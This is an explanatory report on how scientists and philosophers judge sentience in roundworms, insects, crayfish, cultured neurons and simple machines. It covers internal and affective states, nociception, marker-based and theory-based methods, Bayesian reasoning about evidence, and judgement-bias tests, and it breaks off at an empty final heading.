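# Sentience in very simple organisms and small artificial systems: how it is judged

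## Internal states, nociception and sentience

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Most people readily accept that dogs and cats are sentient. Doubts tend to start with fishes and grow with crabs and insects, and many people find the question slightly silly when it is asked of roundworms and slime moulds. Judgments about sentience also affect the law. The first draft of Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covered only vertebrates, and officials had to decide whether to add octopuses, crabs and lobsters. A team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch reviewed more than 300 studies and recommended including them, which Parliament did. Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) extends the inquiry to insects, worms, lab-grown neural tissue and software.

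Very simple agents often behave as if they felt something. An animal hurries away from heat, or takes a risk when it has not eaten, and an observer reads fear or hunger into its behavior. The observer is then conflating three claims of very different strength: that the animal has internal states, that some of these states are affective (positive or negative in character), and that the animal feels any of them. The first claim is easy to establish, but nobody has a decisive test for the third.

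### A hungry worm and a well-fed one

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long, and biologists know its nervous system better than that of any other animal. In *Intestine-to-neuronal signaling alters risk-taking behaviors in food-deprived Caenorhabditis elegans* (2022), Matty, Lau and colleagues put 100 to 200 worms on one side of a dish and a drop of a food-like odour on the other, with a stripe of toxic copper sulphate in between. Only about 20% of well-fed worms crossed the copper. Worms that had gone at least two hours without food were more likely to cross, and the effect was largest at three hours. After three hours back on food, they behaved like well-fed worms again.

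Hunger changed the worms' response to the copper, rather than making them move more or find the odour more attractive. With no copper on the dish, hungry worms reached the odour side about as often as fed worms did, and moved more slowly. With copper and no odour, hungry worms still crossed more than fed worms did.

This result is enough to show an internal state, which is a lasting condition inside an agent that changes how it responds to the same stimulus. The copper was identical for both groups, so the difference lay in the worms. The definition doesn't require a feeling. A phone's low battery is also an internal state, because it stops the phone from fetching email in the background that it would otherwise fetch.

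Biologists do not fully agree on the boundaries of an internal state. The 2021 perspective *Internal State* calls the term "fluid and ill-defined" and proposes basing it on loops of communication between body and brain. This suits the worm, whose hunger signal seems to start in the gut. How widely a state affects behaviour also has to be tested. Matty and colleagues mostly found no effect of hunger when they replaced the copper with fructose, salt or quinine. Price, Braco and colleagues (2026) did find an effect with fructose in *Metabolic state modulates risky foraging behavior*. They placed ten worms at a time inside a ring of very concentrated fructose, with the food odour outside, and half an hour without food was enough to make more of them leave the ring. The two laboratories used different layouts and odour strengths, which may explain the disagreement. In either case, calling a worm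 "hungry" means that particular responses change under particular conditions, and does not imply everything the word suggests in a person.

### From internal state to affective state

An affective state is an internal state that has valence and influences many behaviours. Valence is how positive or negative a state is. Fear and frustration are negative, and contentment is positive. Psychologists usually also describe affective states by their arousal, which ranges from drowsy to highly activated. Tiredness and alarm differ mainly in arousal, while misery and delight differ mainly in valence.

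Paul and Mendl (2025), in *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, use a definition of affect based on reward and punishment, which can be applied to animals that cannot report their states, such as worms. A reward is anything an animal will work for, and a punisher is anything it will work to escape or avoid. Rewards, or the absence of punishers, induce positive affect; punishers, or the absence of rewards, induce negative affect. How hard an animal will work to get something then serves as a measure of how positive it is. Paul and Mendl reserve the word "feelings" for conscious experience and say that some species may have affective states without feelings.

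A hungry worm arguably meets that standard. It will cross a poison to get closer to a food odour. Matty and colleagues list earlier findings that food-deprived worms also hold back their eggs, seldom mate, and respond differently to carbon dioxide, salt and other worms' chemical signals.

Others define the category more narrowly. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, also treats emotions as functional states that may or may not come with experience, but excludes hunger, thirst and pain because they are not about something in the surroundings, as fear is about a predator. On this account, emotions are broader and more flexible than reflexes, and faster than deliberate goal-directed behaviour. A crayfish's escape response is closer to a reflex, since a few neurons trigger it, it is all or nothing, and it ends quickly. *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility*,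 a 2022 review of work on fruit flies, makes a similar distinction. It extends the idea of hunger-like states readily to simple animals, but finds it less clear whether they have states resembling emotions. Whether the worm's hunger counts as affective therefore depends partly on the definition. This report uses the broad definition from here on because it leaves more to test and assumes less about the animal.

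There is a deeper disagreement about what valence is, and Birch sets out three current positions. On the first, valence is a raw quality of experience, such as the pleasantness of eating. On the second, it is a way of representing something as good or bad for oneself, which does not require concepts. On the third, it is a kind of command, roughly "more of this" or "less of this". If valence is a quality of experience, it cannot be unfelt, and a worm that feels nothing has at most a substitute with the same function. If valence represents value, an animal could have it without any experience. Descriptions of affective states in simple animals use the term in this second sense, but that does not settle which position is correct.

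### What feeling adds

The third claim concerns experience. Philosophers call a state phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it, a phrase from Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay on bats. There is something it is like to smell coffee, but presumably not to make red blood cells, although both happen in the same body.

Sentience, as defined here, requires experiences that feel pleasant or unpleasant, which phenomenal consciousness alone does not guarantee. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have speculated that the earliest nerve nets produced experience without content, comparable to static on a television screen. An animal with only that kind of experience would be conscious but not sentient, because nothing would feel pleasant or unpleasant to it. Birch defends this narrower definition on ethical grounds, arguing that what matters most about a pain is that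 it feels bad. A drug that turned a severe pain into an equally intense pleasure would transform medicine, whereas one that left the pain just as bad but made the patient drowsy would be a minor aid.

About 20% of fed worms cross the copper barrier, and a larger share of hungry worms do. These results are compatible with the worms suffering from hunger or feeling nothing at all.

### The burnt hand

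People are most tempted to infer feeling from a response when the stimulus is harmful. When someone touches a hot pan, nerve endings in the skin send a signal up the arm to the spinal cord, where neurons send a command straight back to the muscles. The hand usually starts to pull away before the person feels pain. The pain comes when signals reach the brain. A sharp pain, linked to nerve fibres called Aδ-fibres, comes first, followed by a lingering pain linked to the slower C-fibres.

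Nociception is the detection of harmful stimuli and the response to them, such as pulling a hand away. The sensory neurons that detect these stimuli are called nociceptors. Pain is the unpleasant experience that often follows, but Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023), in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?*, warn that it need not accompany a simple withdrawal. Medicine already relies on this distinction. Scientists who agree on little else about consciousness agree that a spinal cord alone is not enough for sentience. Birch points out that without this agreement, doctors would have to rethink taking organs from brain-dead donors.

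The worm *C. elegans* certainly has nociception, because it detects harmful substances such as copper and moves away from them. Whether it also feels pain is a separate question.

Conversely, an animal that behaves normally after an injury may still be capable of pain. Crump and colleagues mention soldiers who keep fighting after life-threatening wounds because the nervous system can suppress the normal response to injury.

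Sentience includes more than pain, so an animal could fail every test for pain and still have experiences that feel bad. Pain has a sensory part, which locates the injury, and an affective part, which makes it unpleasant, and one can occur without the other. Some people with sepsis describe a feeling of impending doom that has no location in the body. Birch speculates that a serious wound might feel like that to a shark, since the little evidence available suggests that sharks have nociceptors in the head but not in the rest of the body.

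### Neither intelligence nor brain size

The organisms most relevant here have nervous systems of very different sizes, and the table compares them with some more familiar animals.

| Organism | Approximate number of neurons |
|---|---|
| Slime mould (*Physarum polycephalum*) | none; it is a single large cell |
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 in the whole body |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain |
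| Honeybee | 1 million in the brain |
| Zebrafish, adult | 10 million in the brain |
| Octopus, large | 500 million, many of them outside the brain |
| Human | 86 billion in the brain |

The table does not rank sentience, because the way neurons are organised probably matters more than how many there are. A British advisory committee came close to treating the number as a measure of sentience in the early 1990s, when it recommended protecting one species of octopus in research and cited the animal's "large neurological mass". Birch thinks the decision was right but the reason was poor. Most of the neurons in a human brain are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement and appears to contribute nothing to conscious experience.

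Neuron count alone doesn't settle the question for neural organoids either. These are pieces of brain-like tissue that researchers grow from stem cells, and some have about as many neurons as a bee. Birch regards adult insects as "sentience candidates", his term for cases where sentience is too plausible to ignore, but he is sceptical about current organoids, which have no working brainstem and, as far as anyone knows, no sleep-wake cycle. Neuron count still has some relevance for the smallest nervous systems, since one can reasonably wonder whether 302 neurons are enough for any of the mechanisms that theories of consciousness propose.

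Intelligence is also distinct from sentience. In 1958 the philosopher Herbert Feigl separated sentience from sapience, meaning human-level thought, and noted that machines could already play games and carry out proofs while showing no sign of feeling. Intelligence does make sentience easier to detect, because an octopus can master tasks that test for feeling and a human can say where it hurts. Less intelligent animals are harder to test, but that is no reason to think they feel less.

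### DishBrain and the word "sentient"

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system that connected cultured neurons to a simulated version of the arcade game Pong. The cortical neurons, some from mouse embryos and some from human stem cells, grew on a chip that could both stimulate them and record their activity. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position. Activity in some regions of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down. The cells received a brief, predictable pulse when the paddle hit the ball and four seconds of unpredictable stimulation when it missed. Based on a theory called the free energy principle, the researchers expected the network to reorganise its activity to make its input less surprising.

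Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen across 399 sessions. Rallies grew longer in the mouse and human cultures but not in any of the controls, which included chips without cells and a paddle driven by random noise. The human cultures began worse than the controls but ended better. In a further 486 sessions, cultures that received the usual feedback improved, while those that could sense the ball but got no feedback after a miss did not. These results are decent evidence that the cultures learned within a session. Birch adds that they still played poorly in absolute terms and that there was no evidence that they retained what they had learned between sessions.

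The title's other claim, that the neurons exhibit sentience, depends on how the word is defined. Kagan and colleagues counted a system as sentient if it is "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, and they treated electrical pulses from the chip as sensory impressions. Birch accepts that DishBrain meets this definition but objects to the definition itself. It would probably cover living cells in general, including those of a brain-dead person, and so the word would no longer have a connection with experience.

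Neuroscientists had protested earlier in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, where Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) described a widespread negative reaction among scientists to the original paper and its favourable press. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, denying that they had tried to oversell. They wrote that they meant "sentience" to be deflationary, in keeping with a field where "surprise" is a quantity from information theory and a "belief" is a probability distribution. They pointed out that the published paper defined its terms, and proposed that future papers include glossaries until the field agrees on a standard vocabulary.

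This is a fair defence against the charge of hype, or at least of hyping an undefined term, but it does little to justify the definition. If "sentience" was only ever a technical term for adaptive responsiveness, then the experiment gave no evidence that the cells felt anything, and the title misled readers who took it to mean that they did. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth avoids "sentience" entirely because some writers use it to mean responsiveness and others use it to mean experiences that feel good or bad.

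A poor definition of sentience would have more serious consequences in law. Yeates (2022) observes in *Ascribing Sentience* that a definition that is too narrow excludes animals that need protection before anyone has looked at the evidence, while one that is too broad could protect pathogens at the expense of the patients they infect. A definition that counts every adaptive cell as sentient is too broad in this way.

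Even the more careful vocabulary could be applied to DishBrain, whose cultures changed their activity in ways that reduced their exposure to unpredictable stimulation. Someone who extended Paul and Mendl's definition from animals to cells in a dish could call that stimulation a punisher and the state it induced negative affect, but that would not help settle whether the cells feel anything.

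## What can count as evidence of feeling

DishBrain's cultures, worms and people all adapt to their input. To infer feeling from that adaptation, an observer needs a reason to think the two go together, and researchers disagree about where that reason should come from. They have to choose a source before running any tests, because the choice determines which results matter. Most of the literature on method also concerns phenomenal consciousness, which is necessary but not sufficient for sentience.

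### The argument around 1900

George Romanes, a protégé of Charles Darwin, argued by analogy with himself. When an animal acted in a way similar to his own, he inferred that it had a similar mental state. He often relied on anecdotes. Conwy Lloyd Morgan distrusted the anecdotes but kept the analogy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness*, Morgan saw two inductive steps in the analogy, from oneself to other people and from people to animals, and worried that the second would make animals look too human. In 1894 he proposed what is now called Morgan's canon, the rule that one should never explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will do.

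Morgan's canon doesn't settle how low an explanation can go. The physiologist Jacques Loeb explained behaviour in terms of physics and chemistry. On his account, a moth flies to a lamp because light on one side of its body changes the pull of its muscles until it faces the source. He called this forced movement a tropism. The zoologist Herbert Jennings, who studied single cells, thought their behaviour was too variable to explain this way. He suggested that if amoebae were big enough to meet every day, people would attribute hunger and pain to them as readily as to dogs. Margaret Floy Washburn drew on Jennings in her 1908 textbook to speculate about what an amoeba might experience, since nobody could prove that it experienced nothing.

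In 1905 the psychologist Robert Yerkes tried to turn the dispute into a checklist of six criteria. Three concerned the body: its general organisation, whether it had a nervous system, and how specialised that system was. The others concerned behaviour: telling stimuli apart, learning, and varying a response. *C. elegans* would do quite well, since it has specialised neurons and can learn to avoid a salt that experimenters have paired with garlic, an example the philosopher Kristin Andrews gives in *What is it like to be a crab?* But Yerkes had no independent way to check that his criteria went with consciousness, and this is still the main difficulty. From 1913 John B. Watson and other behaviourists persuaded many American psychologists to drop the question.

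### Applying a theory of consciousness

One independent check is to work out what separates conscious from unconscious processing in people, then see whether the organism has it. Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, calls this the "theory-heavy" approach. His main example is global workspace theory, which posits a brain mechanism that gathers information from perception, emotion and memory and broadcasts it to many other systems, including those for planning, reasoning and speech. In this theory, information becomes conscious when it is broadcast. Much of the evidence comes from experiments such as backward masking, in which a second image follows the first so quickly that people don't report seeing the first. Researchers can then compare how the brain processes seen and unseen images.

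These experiments depend on people who can report what they saw. A worm cannot speak and presumably cannot reason as humans do, though it does combine signals from different senses. Birch argues that the theory does not specify how much of the human network could be missing before the remainder stopped being conscious, and that to work this out researchers would already need to know which animals and which brain-damaged patients are conscious. If any broadcast were enough, very simple robots would count as conscious.

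Other theories require less for sentience, so they are easier to apply to simple animals. But the evidence for them is weaker, because it has to come from people who cannot report their experiences, such as children born without most of their cortex. Birch calls this the dilemma of demandingness: the stronger the human evidence for a theory's requirements, the less useful those requirements are for judging whether a worm is sentient.

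The philosopher Jonah Branding (2025), in *Can a marker approach exclude?*, compares the problem of judging which creatures are conscious to studying bottle openers. Someone who had only ever seen corkscrews might conclude that opening a wine bottle takes a screw. A guest who opened one by pumping air under the cork would show them their mistake, but there is no equivalent check for consciousness. A general theory would have to cover every kind of conscious creature, but researchers would need that theory to know which creatures are conscious.

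A theory of consciousness could in principle give a yes or no answer for the worm *C. elegans*, but at present that answer would mostly depend on which theory was chosen. In The Transmitter's *Babies, bees and bots*, the philosopher Tim Bayne recalls that he and Anil Seth listed 22 neurobiological theories in a 2022 review that they regarded as highly selective. Under integrated information theory, even some photodiodes are conscious, so the worm would easily qualify.

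### Collecting markers

A marker is an observable feature that raises or lowers the probability of sentience without settling the question. In *Evaluating animal consciousness*, Andrews, Birch and Sebo (2025) recommend looking for markers instead of waiting for the right theory. Jeff Sebo describes the steps in Scientific American's *The Secret to Understanding Animal Consciousness May Be Joy*. People can tell pain from mere nociception by introspection. Researchers identify the behaviours, such as nursing a wound, and the anatomical features that go with pain, and look for roughly similar features in an animal. They then estimate a probability of consciousness, even if it is only "high", "medium" or "low".

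The same marker can be stronger evidence in one kind of system than in another. York University's *Researchers outline new approach for better assessing animal consciousness* quotes the three researchers' example of fluent language, which is a marker of certain conscious thoughts in a human but is weak evidence on its own in a chatbot that simulates human conversation.

The method's critics doubt that it can work without a theory of consciousness. The philosopher Michael Tye has proposed that if an animal behaves as people do when they are in pain, one may infer that pain causes the behaviour, unless there is a "defeater", a reason to think that the causes differ. Birch argues that it is hard to know what counts as a defeater. Roundworms learn to avoid harmful stimuli, and so do rat spinal cords that experimenters have disconnected from the brain. Most people want to reject the inference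 to pain in the spinal cord. Tye would also reject it in the worm, which he thinks has too few neurons, but the judgement that 300 neurons are too few already depends on a view about what consciousness requires.

Birch's "theory-light" compromise assumes only that consciously perceiving a stimulus makes some group of mental tasks easier. In people, for example, learning to link a tone with a puff of air that comes a second later seems to require awareness of both. This approach gives researchers a reason to favour some markers over others, but it assumes that consciousness has a similar function in other species.

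A tougher sceptic would reject behavioural markers altogether. In *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, Birch (2025) presents this argument as a conversation in which the sceptic cites blindsight. People with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and report no vision in part or all of the visual field, but they still respond to what is there. One patient who reported being completely blind walked down a long corridor and avoided every obstacle. The sceptic asks why an animal's skilful behaviour should count as evidence of experience if this can happen without it.

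The moderate character replies that blindsight is an abnormality, and that a feeling of excitement explains a dog's behaviour with a ball much better than an unconscious substitute that people invoke only for animals. This is a good answer for dogs but a weaker one for roundworms, which show far less behaviour to explain.

### How far one marker moves the probability

Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives an animal a 10% chance of being sentient, then finds that it has a marker three times as likely in sentient as in non-sentient animals. Among 1,000 such species, 100 would be sentient and 900 would not. If 60% of the sentient species and 20% of the others had the marker, 60 sentient and 180 non-sentient species would have it. The probability that an animal with the marker is sentient is therefore 60 in 240, or 25%, up from 10%.

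The general rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is easiest to apply with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (rate in sentient animals ÷ rate in non-sentient animals)

A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by three gives 3 to 9, which is 25% again.

Now suppose that 60% of the non-sentient species also have the marker. Then 60 sentient and 540 non-sentient species have it, and the probability that a species with the marker is sentient is still 10%. The marker is therefore no evidence about whether an animal is sentient, even if the behaviour looks exactly like human pain.

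The starting figure also matters a lot. The same three-to-one marker raises a starting probability of 1% to about 3%, and one of 50% to 75%. In *Everything and nothing is conscious*, Sebo (2026) thinks scientists have tended to start too low. For beings that seem relevantly similar to known conscious ones, he suggests something like 25%, 50% or 75%, or an openly vague range such as 10% to 90%. This marker would shift that range to roughly 25% to 96%. A neutral starting point is hard to find. In a 2020 survey that Andrews cites, about 24% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards consciousness in worms, compared with 35% for flies and 65% for fish. Those are shares of philosophers, not probabilities, but they show how much reasonable people's starting views differ.

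The ratio is even harder to estimate, because nobody has a group of animals known to be non-sentient in which to count markers. Machines are the obvious substitute. Marian Stamp Dawkins, who studies animal welfare, argues in *Unconscious humans, autonomous machines and the difficulty of knowing which animals are sentient* that simple machines could easily meet all eight criteria that Birch's group uses for pain in crabs. This greatly weakens the criteria as evidence when the thing being assessed is a machine, because the ratio may be close to one.

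It is less clear that a marker loses its value as evidence of feeling in animals when an engineer builds a machine to show it. If the machine feels nothing, then the marker is possible without feeling, but we can't infer from this how often evolution produces it without feeling. Still, if the behaviour needs only a few components, it seems likely that evolution has produced it without feeling many times.

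### Treating sentience as a natural kind

Bayne and Shea, in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, propose a way to improve a list of markers without first settling on a theory. They model it on hepatitis, which doctors once diagnosed from jaundice, fever and an examination of the abdomen. As doctors tracked which signs occurred together, they noticed that one form spread in outbreaks, while another had a longer incubation period and no obvious chain of transmission. They later connected the second form with blood transfusions, and eventually found the viruses responsible. A test for the virus can now overrule a diagnosis based on the original signs.

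Researchers who only check new markers of consciousness against old ones can never find out that the old ones were wrong. Bayne and Shea want them to start with a broad set of signs, such as verbal report, voluntary control and certain kinds of learning, and see which appear and disappear together. If the signs cluster more than chance would predict, and do so for a single reason, they probably reflect a natural kind, which is a real grouping in nature like a disease or a chemical element. Researchers can then look for the mechanism behind the cluster and revise the list of signs.

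Birch describes a possible test for awareness in bees. Experimenters would pick several abilities that depend on awareness in humans, then interfere with the bee's perception by masking or distraction. If the same interference disabled all of those abilities but left simpler learning intact, the result would support both using those abilities as markers of awareness and the assumption that the interference had made perception unconscious.

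The same experiment would be informative in a roundworm only if the worm had several such abilities, since one alone, such as learned avoidance, wouldn't show a cluster. Bayne and Shea also allow for borderline cases. If the mechanism behind the cluster comes in degrees, a very simple animal might have it only in part, and there might be no definite answer to whether the animal is conscious. That conclusion is odd, but biologists accept a similar one about whether certain things are alive.

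*Consciousness as a natural kind and the methodological puzzle of consciousness* (2022) objects that the strategy cannot separate consciousness from cognitive access, the availability of information for reasoning and controlling action. Some experiences may never have been recorded as experiences, and a cluster drawn from the rest could be a cluster of access rather than consciousness. Nicholas Shea, who is more hopeful, argued in 2012 that finding one underlying kind would show that experience and access always occur together, while finding two would be some evidence that one can occur without the other.

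It is unclear how widely a marker found in humans applies. For example, when people hear the pattern AAAB several times and then AAAA, their brains produce a "surprise" response to the final tone, apparently only when they are conscious. Researchers have found this response in newborns and perhaps in late-stage fetuses, and Bayne has used it as evidence about when consciousness begins. He admits that it might not mean the same thing in an infant as in an adult, and that finding it in an AI system would show little or nothing. He suggests using the best theories to judge where a marker applies and then using the markers to correct the theories. This is sensible, but it will take longest to help with worms, because the process starts with humans and worms are so different from us.

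### Can a marker method rule anything out?

Branding asks what follows when an animal lacks the markers of consciousness. On what he calls the symmetry view, good evidence that the markers are missing is evidence that the animal isn't conscious. On the asymmetry view, markers can only count in favour of consciousness, so whether an animal without any is conscious remains an open question.

Taken literally, the asymmetry view conflicts with the rules of probability. If a marker's presence raises the probability of sentience, its absence must lower it, at least slightly. Branding makes this point about Andrews's analogy with COVID tests, noting that a negative result reduces the chance that someone is infected. The rows below show how much a missing marker lowers the probability of sentience when the starting probability is 10% and the marker is three times as common in sentient animals as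 in non-sentient ones.

| Sentient animals with the marker | Non-sentient animals with the marker | Probability of sentience if present | Probability of sentience if absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 20% | 25% | 5.3% |
| 30% | 10% | 25% | 8.0% |
| 3% | 1% | 25% | 9.8% |

A positive result is equally strong evidence in every row. A negative result nearly rules out sentience in the first row but is almost no evidence against it in the last. To tell which row applies, a researcher would need to know how many sentient animals have the marker, including any that are nothing like humans. Branding compares markers to a metal detector, which finds gold rings but can miss titanium because titanium conducts poorly, so silence means only that there is no metal it can detect.

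Whether the absence of markers is evidence against sentience depends partly on where the markers came from. If they came from a theory of human consciousness, their absence is informative only if other creatures cannot be conscious by a different mechanism. If they came from analogy with creatures that people readily recognise as conscious, the sample may be biased. Branding compares this to training a program to recognise flowers using only yellow daffodils and then showing it a purple pansy.

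The best argument that some animals aren't conscious is based on the function of consciousness. Several writers think it evolved to combine information from different senses so that an animal can decide what to do in new situations. If so, an animal that never does this probably lacks consciousness. Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt used similar reasoning in 2016 to exclude roundworms and flatworms, partly because the worms didn't appear to make trade-offs and wouldn't give themselves painkillers or rewards.

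Branding doubts that anyone has established one function for consciousness across species. Keratin forms scales and claws in reptiles, but someone who studied only reptiles would never guess that it also forms fur. A marker may also only seem to be missing, as Feinberg and Mallatt's example shows. In work by Matty and colleagues, hungry worms crossed copper to reach a food odour, which looks at least superficially like a trade-off. If nobody has properly tested for a marker, the probability of sentience should not change. Birch's group made a similar proviso in 2022, calling sentience unlikely only where high-quality work shows the other indicators to be absent.

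Branding's answer is that missing markers cannot rule out sentience, though he says this rests on views that others may reasonably dispute. He is surely right that they cannot prove an animal isn't sentient. But a well-tested animal that lacks a long list of markers should get a lower probability of sentience than one that has them, unless there is no reason to expect sentient animals to have those markers. In that case, finding them wouldn't have been much evidence of sentience either.

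### Assuming that all animals are conscious

Andrews (2022) thinks the exclusion problem is serious enough to justify changing the question. In *All Animals are Conscious*, she argues that the marker approach almost guarantees a positive answer for any animal that someone investigates, including sponges, which have no neurons. Faunalytics' *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?* summarises the reasoning in her longer 2024 paper. Scientists keep discovering new markers, they tend to downgrade old ones rather than discard them, and no accepted marker counts against consciousness, so an animal that fails the current tests could still pass later ones.

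In a paper in *Mind & Language*, Andrews uses the roundworm as a test case because it meets several of the criteria that people use to judge whether crabs are conscious. She sees three options: accept that the worms are conscious, reject those markers, or stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious. She chooses the third. She argues that reliable tests will need a secure theory of consciousness, and that scientists are more likely to find one if they assume that all animals are conscious and study how they differ.

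Andrews makes an appealing case for starting with simple animals. In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch, who helped to make consciousness a respectable scientific subject, recommended studying vision in mammals and saw little use in arguing about octopuses, fruit flies or nematodes. Andrews compares their approach to learning how machines add by taking apart an electric calculator instead of an abacus. Biologists already use the nematode *C. elegans* to study ageing and nicotine addiction, and she sees no good reason not to use it to study consciousness too.

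The assumption cannot show that a worm is conscious. In *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, Andrews treats it as open to revision and expects that some species might turn out not to be conscious. It's less clear how researchers would find this out. If worms feel nothing, a theory fitted partly to worms will be too permissive and could seem to confirm that they are conscious. Andrews also recommends comparing conscious and unconscious behaviour within a species, which might expose the error, but only if researchers can tell the two apart in a worm. *Against the search for a general theory of consciousness* rejects her goal of a general theory, arguing that none is attainable and that research can proceed with a variety of markers instead.

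Sebo defends a weaker version. He distinguishes a working hypothesis, which scientists adopt because it leads to good experiments, from an "actual hypothesis", which reflects what they think the evidence supports. Someone could therefore design a study of what salt tastes like to a roundworm while putting the chance that the worm tastes anything at all at 10%. Sebo agrees with Andrews that assuming consciousness often produces better questions, but warns that people who work with an assumption for long enough may start to believe it.

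## Tests for moods, likes and other affective states

A researcher who assumes, for an experiment, that a worm or a bee has feelings still needs something to measure. Many start with affective states. To show that an animal has one, they have to rule out a reflex, which is a fixed response that ends when the stimulus does or soon afterwards.

### Four properties of an emotion-like state

In 2014 the neuroscientists David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs proposed four properties that different emotions share and simple reflexes mostly lack: persistence, scaling, valence and generalisation. A driver who narrowly avoids a crash shows all four. The driver's hands still shake ten minutes later (persistence), and they would have shaken more after a closer miss (scaling). The state is unpleasant (valence), and it affects behaviour in other situations (generalisation), so the driver may snap at a passenger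 or refuse to overtake when it would be safe. An experimenter can look for these properties in any species without first deciding which emotion the animal has, such as whether a fly is frightened or annoyed.

In *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*, Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues (2026) use a longer list, which adds that emotions are automatic, involve the whole body and can communicate something to others. They warn against relying on defensive behaviour alone. Sea slugs that have learned to expect something harmful withdraw their heads, release ink and eat less. Each response could be a separate reflex, even though together they look a lot like conditioned fear in a mammal.

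Gibson and colleagues looked for the four properties in fruit flies in 2015. They shut the flies in an arena and repeatedly passed a shadow overhead, as a predator might. The flies walked faster, hopped and occasionally froze. More shadows produced a stronger response, which continued after the shadows stopped. The shadows also drove feeding flies off their food, and the flies took longer to return after more shadows. Baciadonna and colleagues treat the flight from food as evidence of negative valence and generalisation.

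The roundworm *C. elegans* does something similar after an electric shock. In 2023 Tee and colleagues gave worms five seconds of alternating current on a layer of bacteria, their food. Worms normally slow down on food, but these sped up two- to threefold and kept up the pace for more than a minute after the current stopped. Signalling molecules called neuropeptides affected how long the response lasted, so the persistence seems to come from the worm's nervous system rather than from a leftover effect of the current. The researchers also found signs of scaling and negative valence, with a weaker case for generalisation, and suggested that the response might be a form of emotion akin to fear.

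Persistence and scaling turn out to be easy to produce. Gibson and colleagues could model the flies' state as a "leaky integrator", which works like a bucket with a hole in it. Each shadow adds some water, and the water drains away between shadows. If *s* is the water level, then between shadows

ds/dt = −s/τ

where τ (tau) sets how slowly the bucket drains. If τ were 20 seconds, about 37% of the level would remain after 20 seconds and 5% after a minute. More shadows would fill the bucket higher, and it would then take longer to empty. So a single variable can account for two of the four properties.

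Valence and generalisation are harder to show, because the same state has to change several behaviours in ways that suit an animal in danger. The evidence for both is thin and comes largely from one result for each animal: the flies left the food, and the worms ignored it.

### Anxious crayfish and flies that give up

Other experiments test whether a bad experience changes behaviour in a new setting. Crayfish prefer the dark but normally also explore the lit arms of a maze. After electric shocks or harassment by another crayfish, they explore less and avoid the light more. Serotonin injections have a similar effect, and chlordiazepoxide, a drug prescribed for anxiety, removes it. Baciadonna and colleagues call this state anxiety rather than fear because the crayfish are responding to possible danger, not an immediate threat.

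The evidence for "learned helplessness" in fruit flies is more mixed. In one design, two flies receive the same bursts of heat, but only one can stop the heat by walking. The fly without control later moves more slowly, pauses more often and is worse at escaping. Since both received the same heat, the difference must come from the lack of control. But in a later version with electric shocks, the loss of control had no effect on courtship or on walking in an open space. A general state of despair should have affected both, so the flies may only have learned that walking doesn't help in that situation.

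After long periods of vibration, flies walk less of their own accord, court less and respond less to sweetness. They still move towards light, so they are not just exhausted or injured. Their brains contain less serotonin and dopamine, and antidepressants such as fluoxetine and lithium restore both the chemistry and the behaviour.

These drug results make it more likely that flies, crayfish and people regulate such states with some of the same chemistry. They don't show that the states are felt, since a drug that makes a crayfish enter a lit corridor may change its behaviour without relieving any distress.

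### The judgement-bias test

The best-known test for moods in animals is based on how people respond to ambiguity. People in a bad mood tend to expect worse outcomes from ambiguous information (Mendl, 2026, *Shared feelings?*). Mendl helped devise a version for rats in 2004. Researchers have since used the test in more than 200 studies, though in few insects apart from honeybees, bumblebees and fruit flies.

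The experimenter first trains animals on two cues, such as a blue card that marks sugar water and a green card that marks plain water, until they go quickly to blue and avoid green or approach it slowly. The experimenter then treats half of the animals in a way that should put them in a good or bad mood. Finally, each animal sees a blue-green card for the first time. Researchers call the treated animals "optimistic" if they approach this card more readily than the untreated animals do, and "pessimistic" if they approach it less readily.

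A simple model shows what the test has to separate. Suppose an animal approaches the ambiguous card when

p × R > (1 − p) × C

where *p* is its estimate of the chance that the card means a reward, *R* is the value of the reward, and *C* is the cost of being wrong. Optimism means a higher *p*. This would be a sensible use for a mood, because an animal that has just had several bad experiences is probably somewhere that bad things happen. But an animal that is hungrier, and so values the reward more, will also approach more often, even if *p* hasn't changed. Much of the dispute about bees is over which of these quantities changed.

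### Shaken honeybees

Bateson and colleagues published the first version of the test for bees in 2011. Honeybees extend their mouthparts (the proboscis) when they expect sugar, and the experimenters used this response as the measure of approach. The bees learned that a mixture of one part hexanol to nine parts octanone came with sugar, and that the reverse mixture came with bitter quinine. The experimenters then shook half the bees for 60 seconds, to imitate a predator attacking the nest, and offered all of them mixtures in ratios of 3:7, 1:1 and 7:3.

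Compared with the others, the shaken bees responded less often to the ambiguous smells closer to the quinine mixture. Their haemolymph, the insect equivalent of blood, also contained less dopamine, octopamine and serotonin.

Either pessimism or a better sense of smell would explain this result. If shaking made the bees more alert, they might have become better at recognising that a mixture resembled the one that came with quinine. Baciadonna and colleagues regard this as a possible explanation. Both explanations predict a difference on the quinine side of the scale, so finding it there doesn't help to decide between them.

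### Bumblebees and an unexpected drop of sugar

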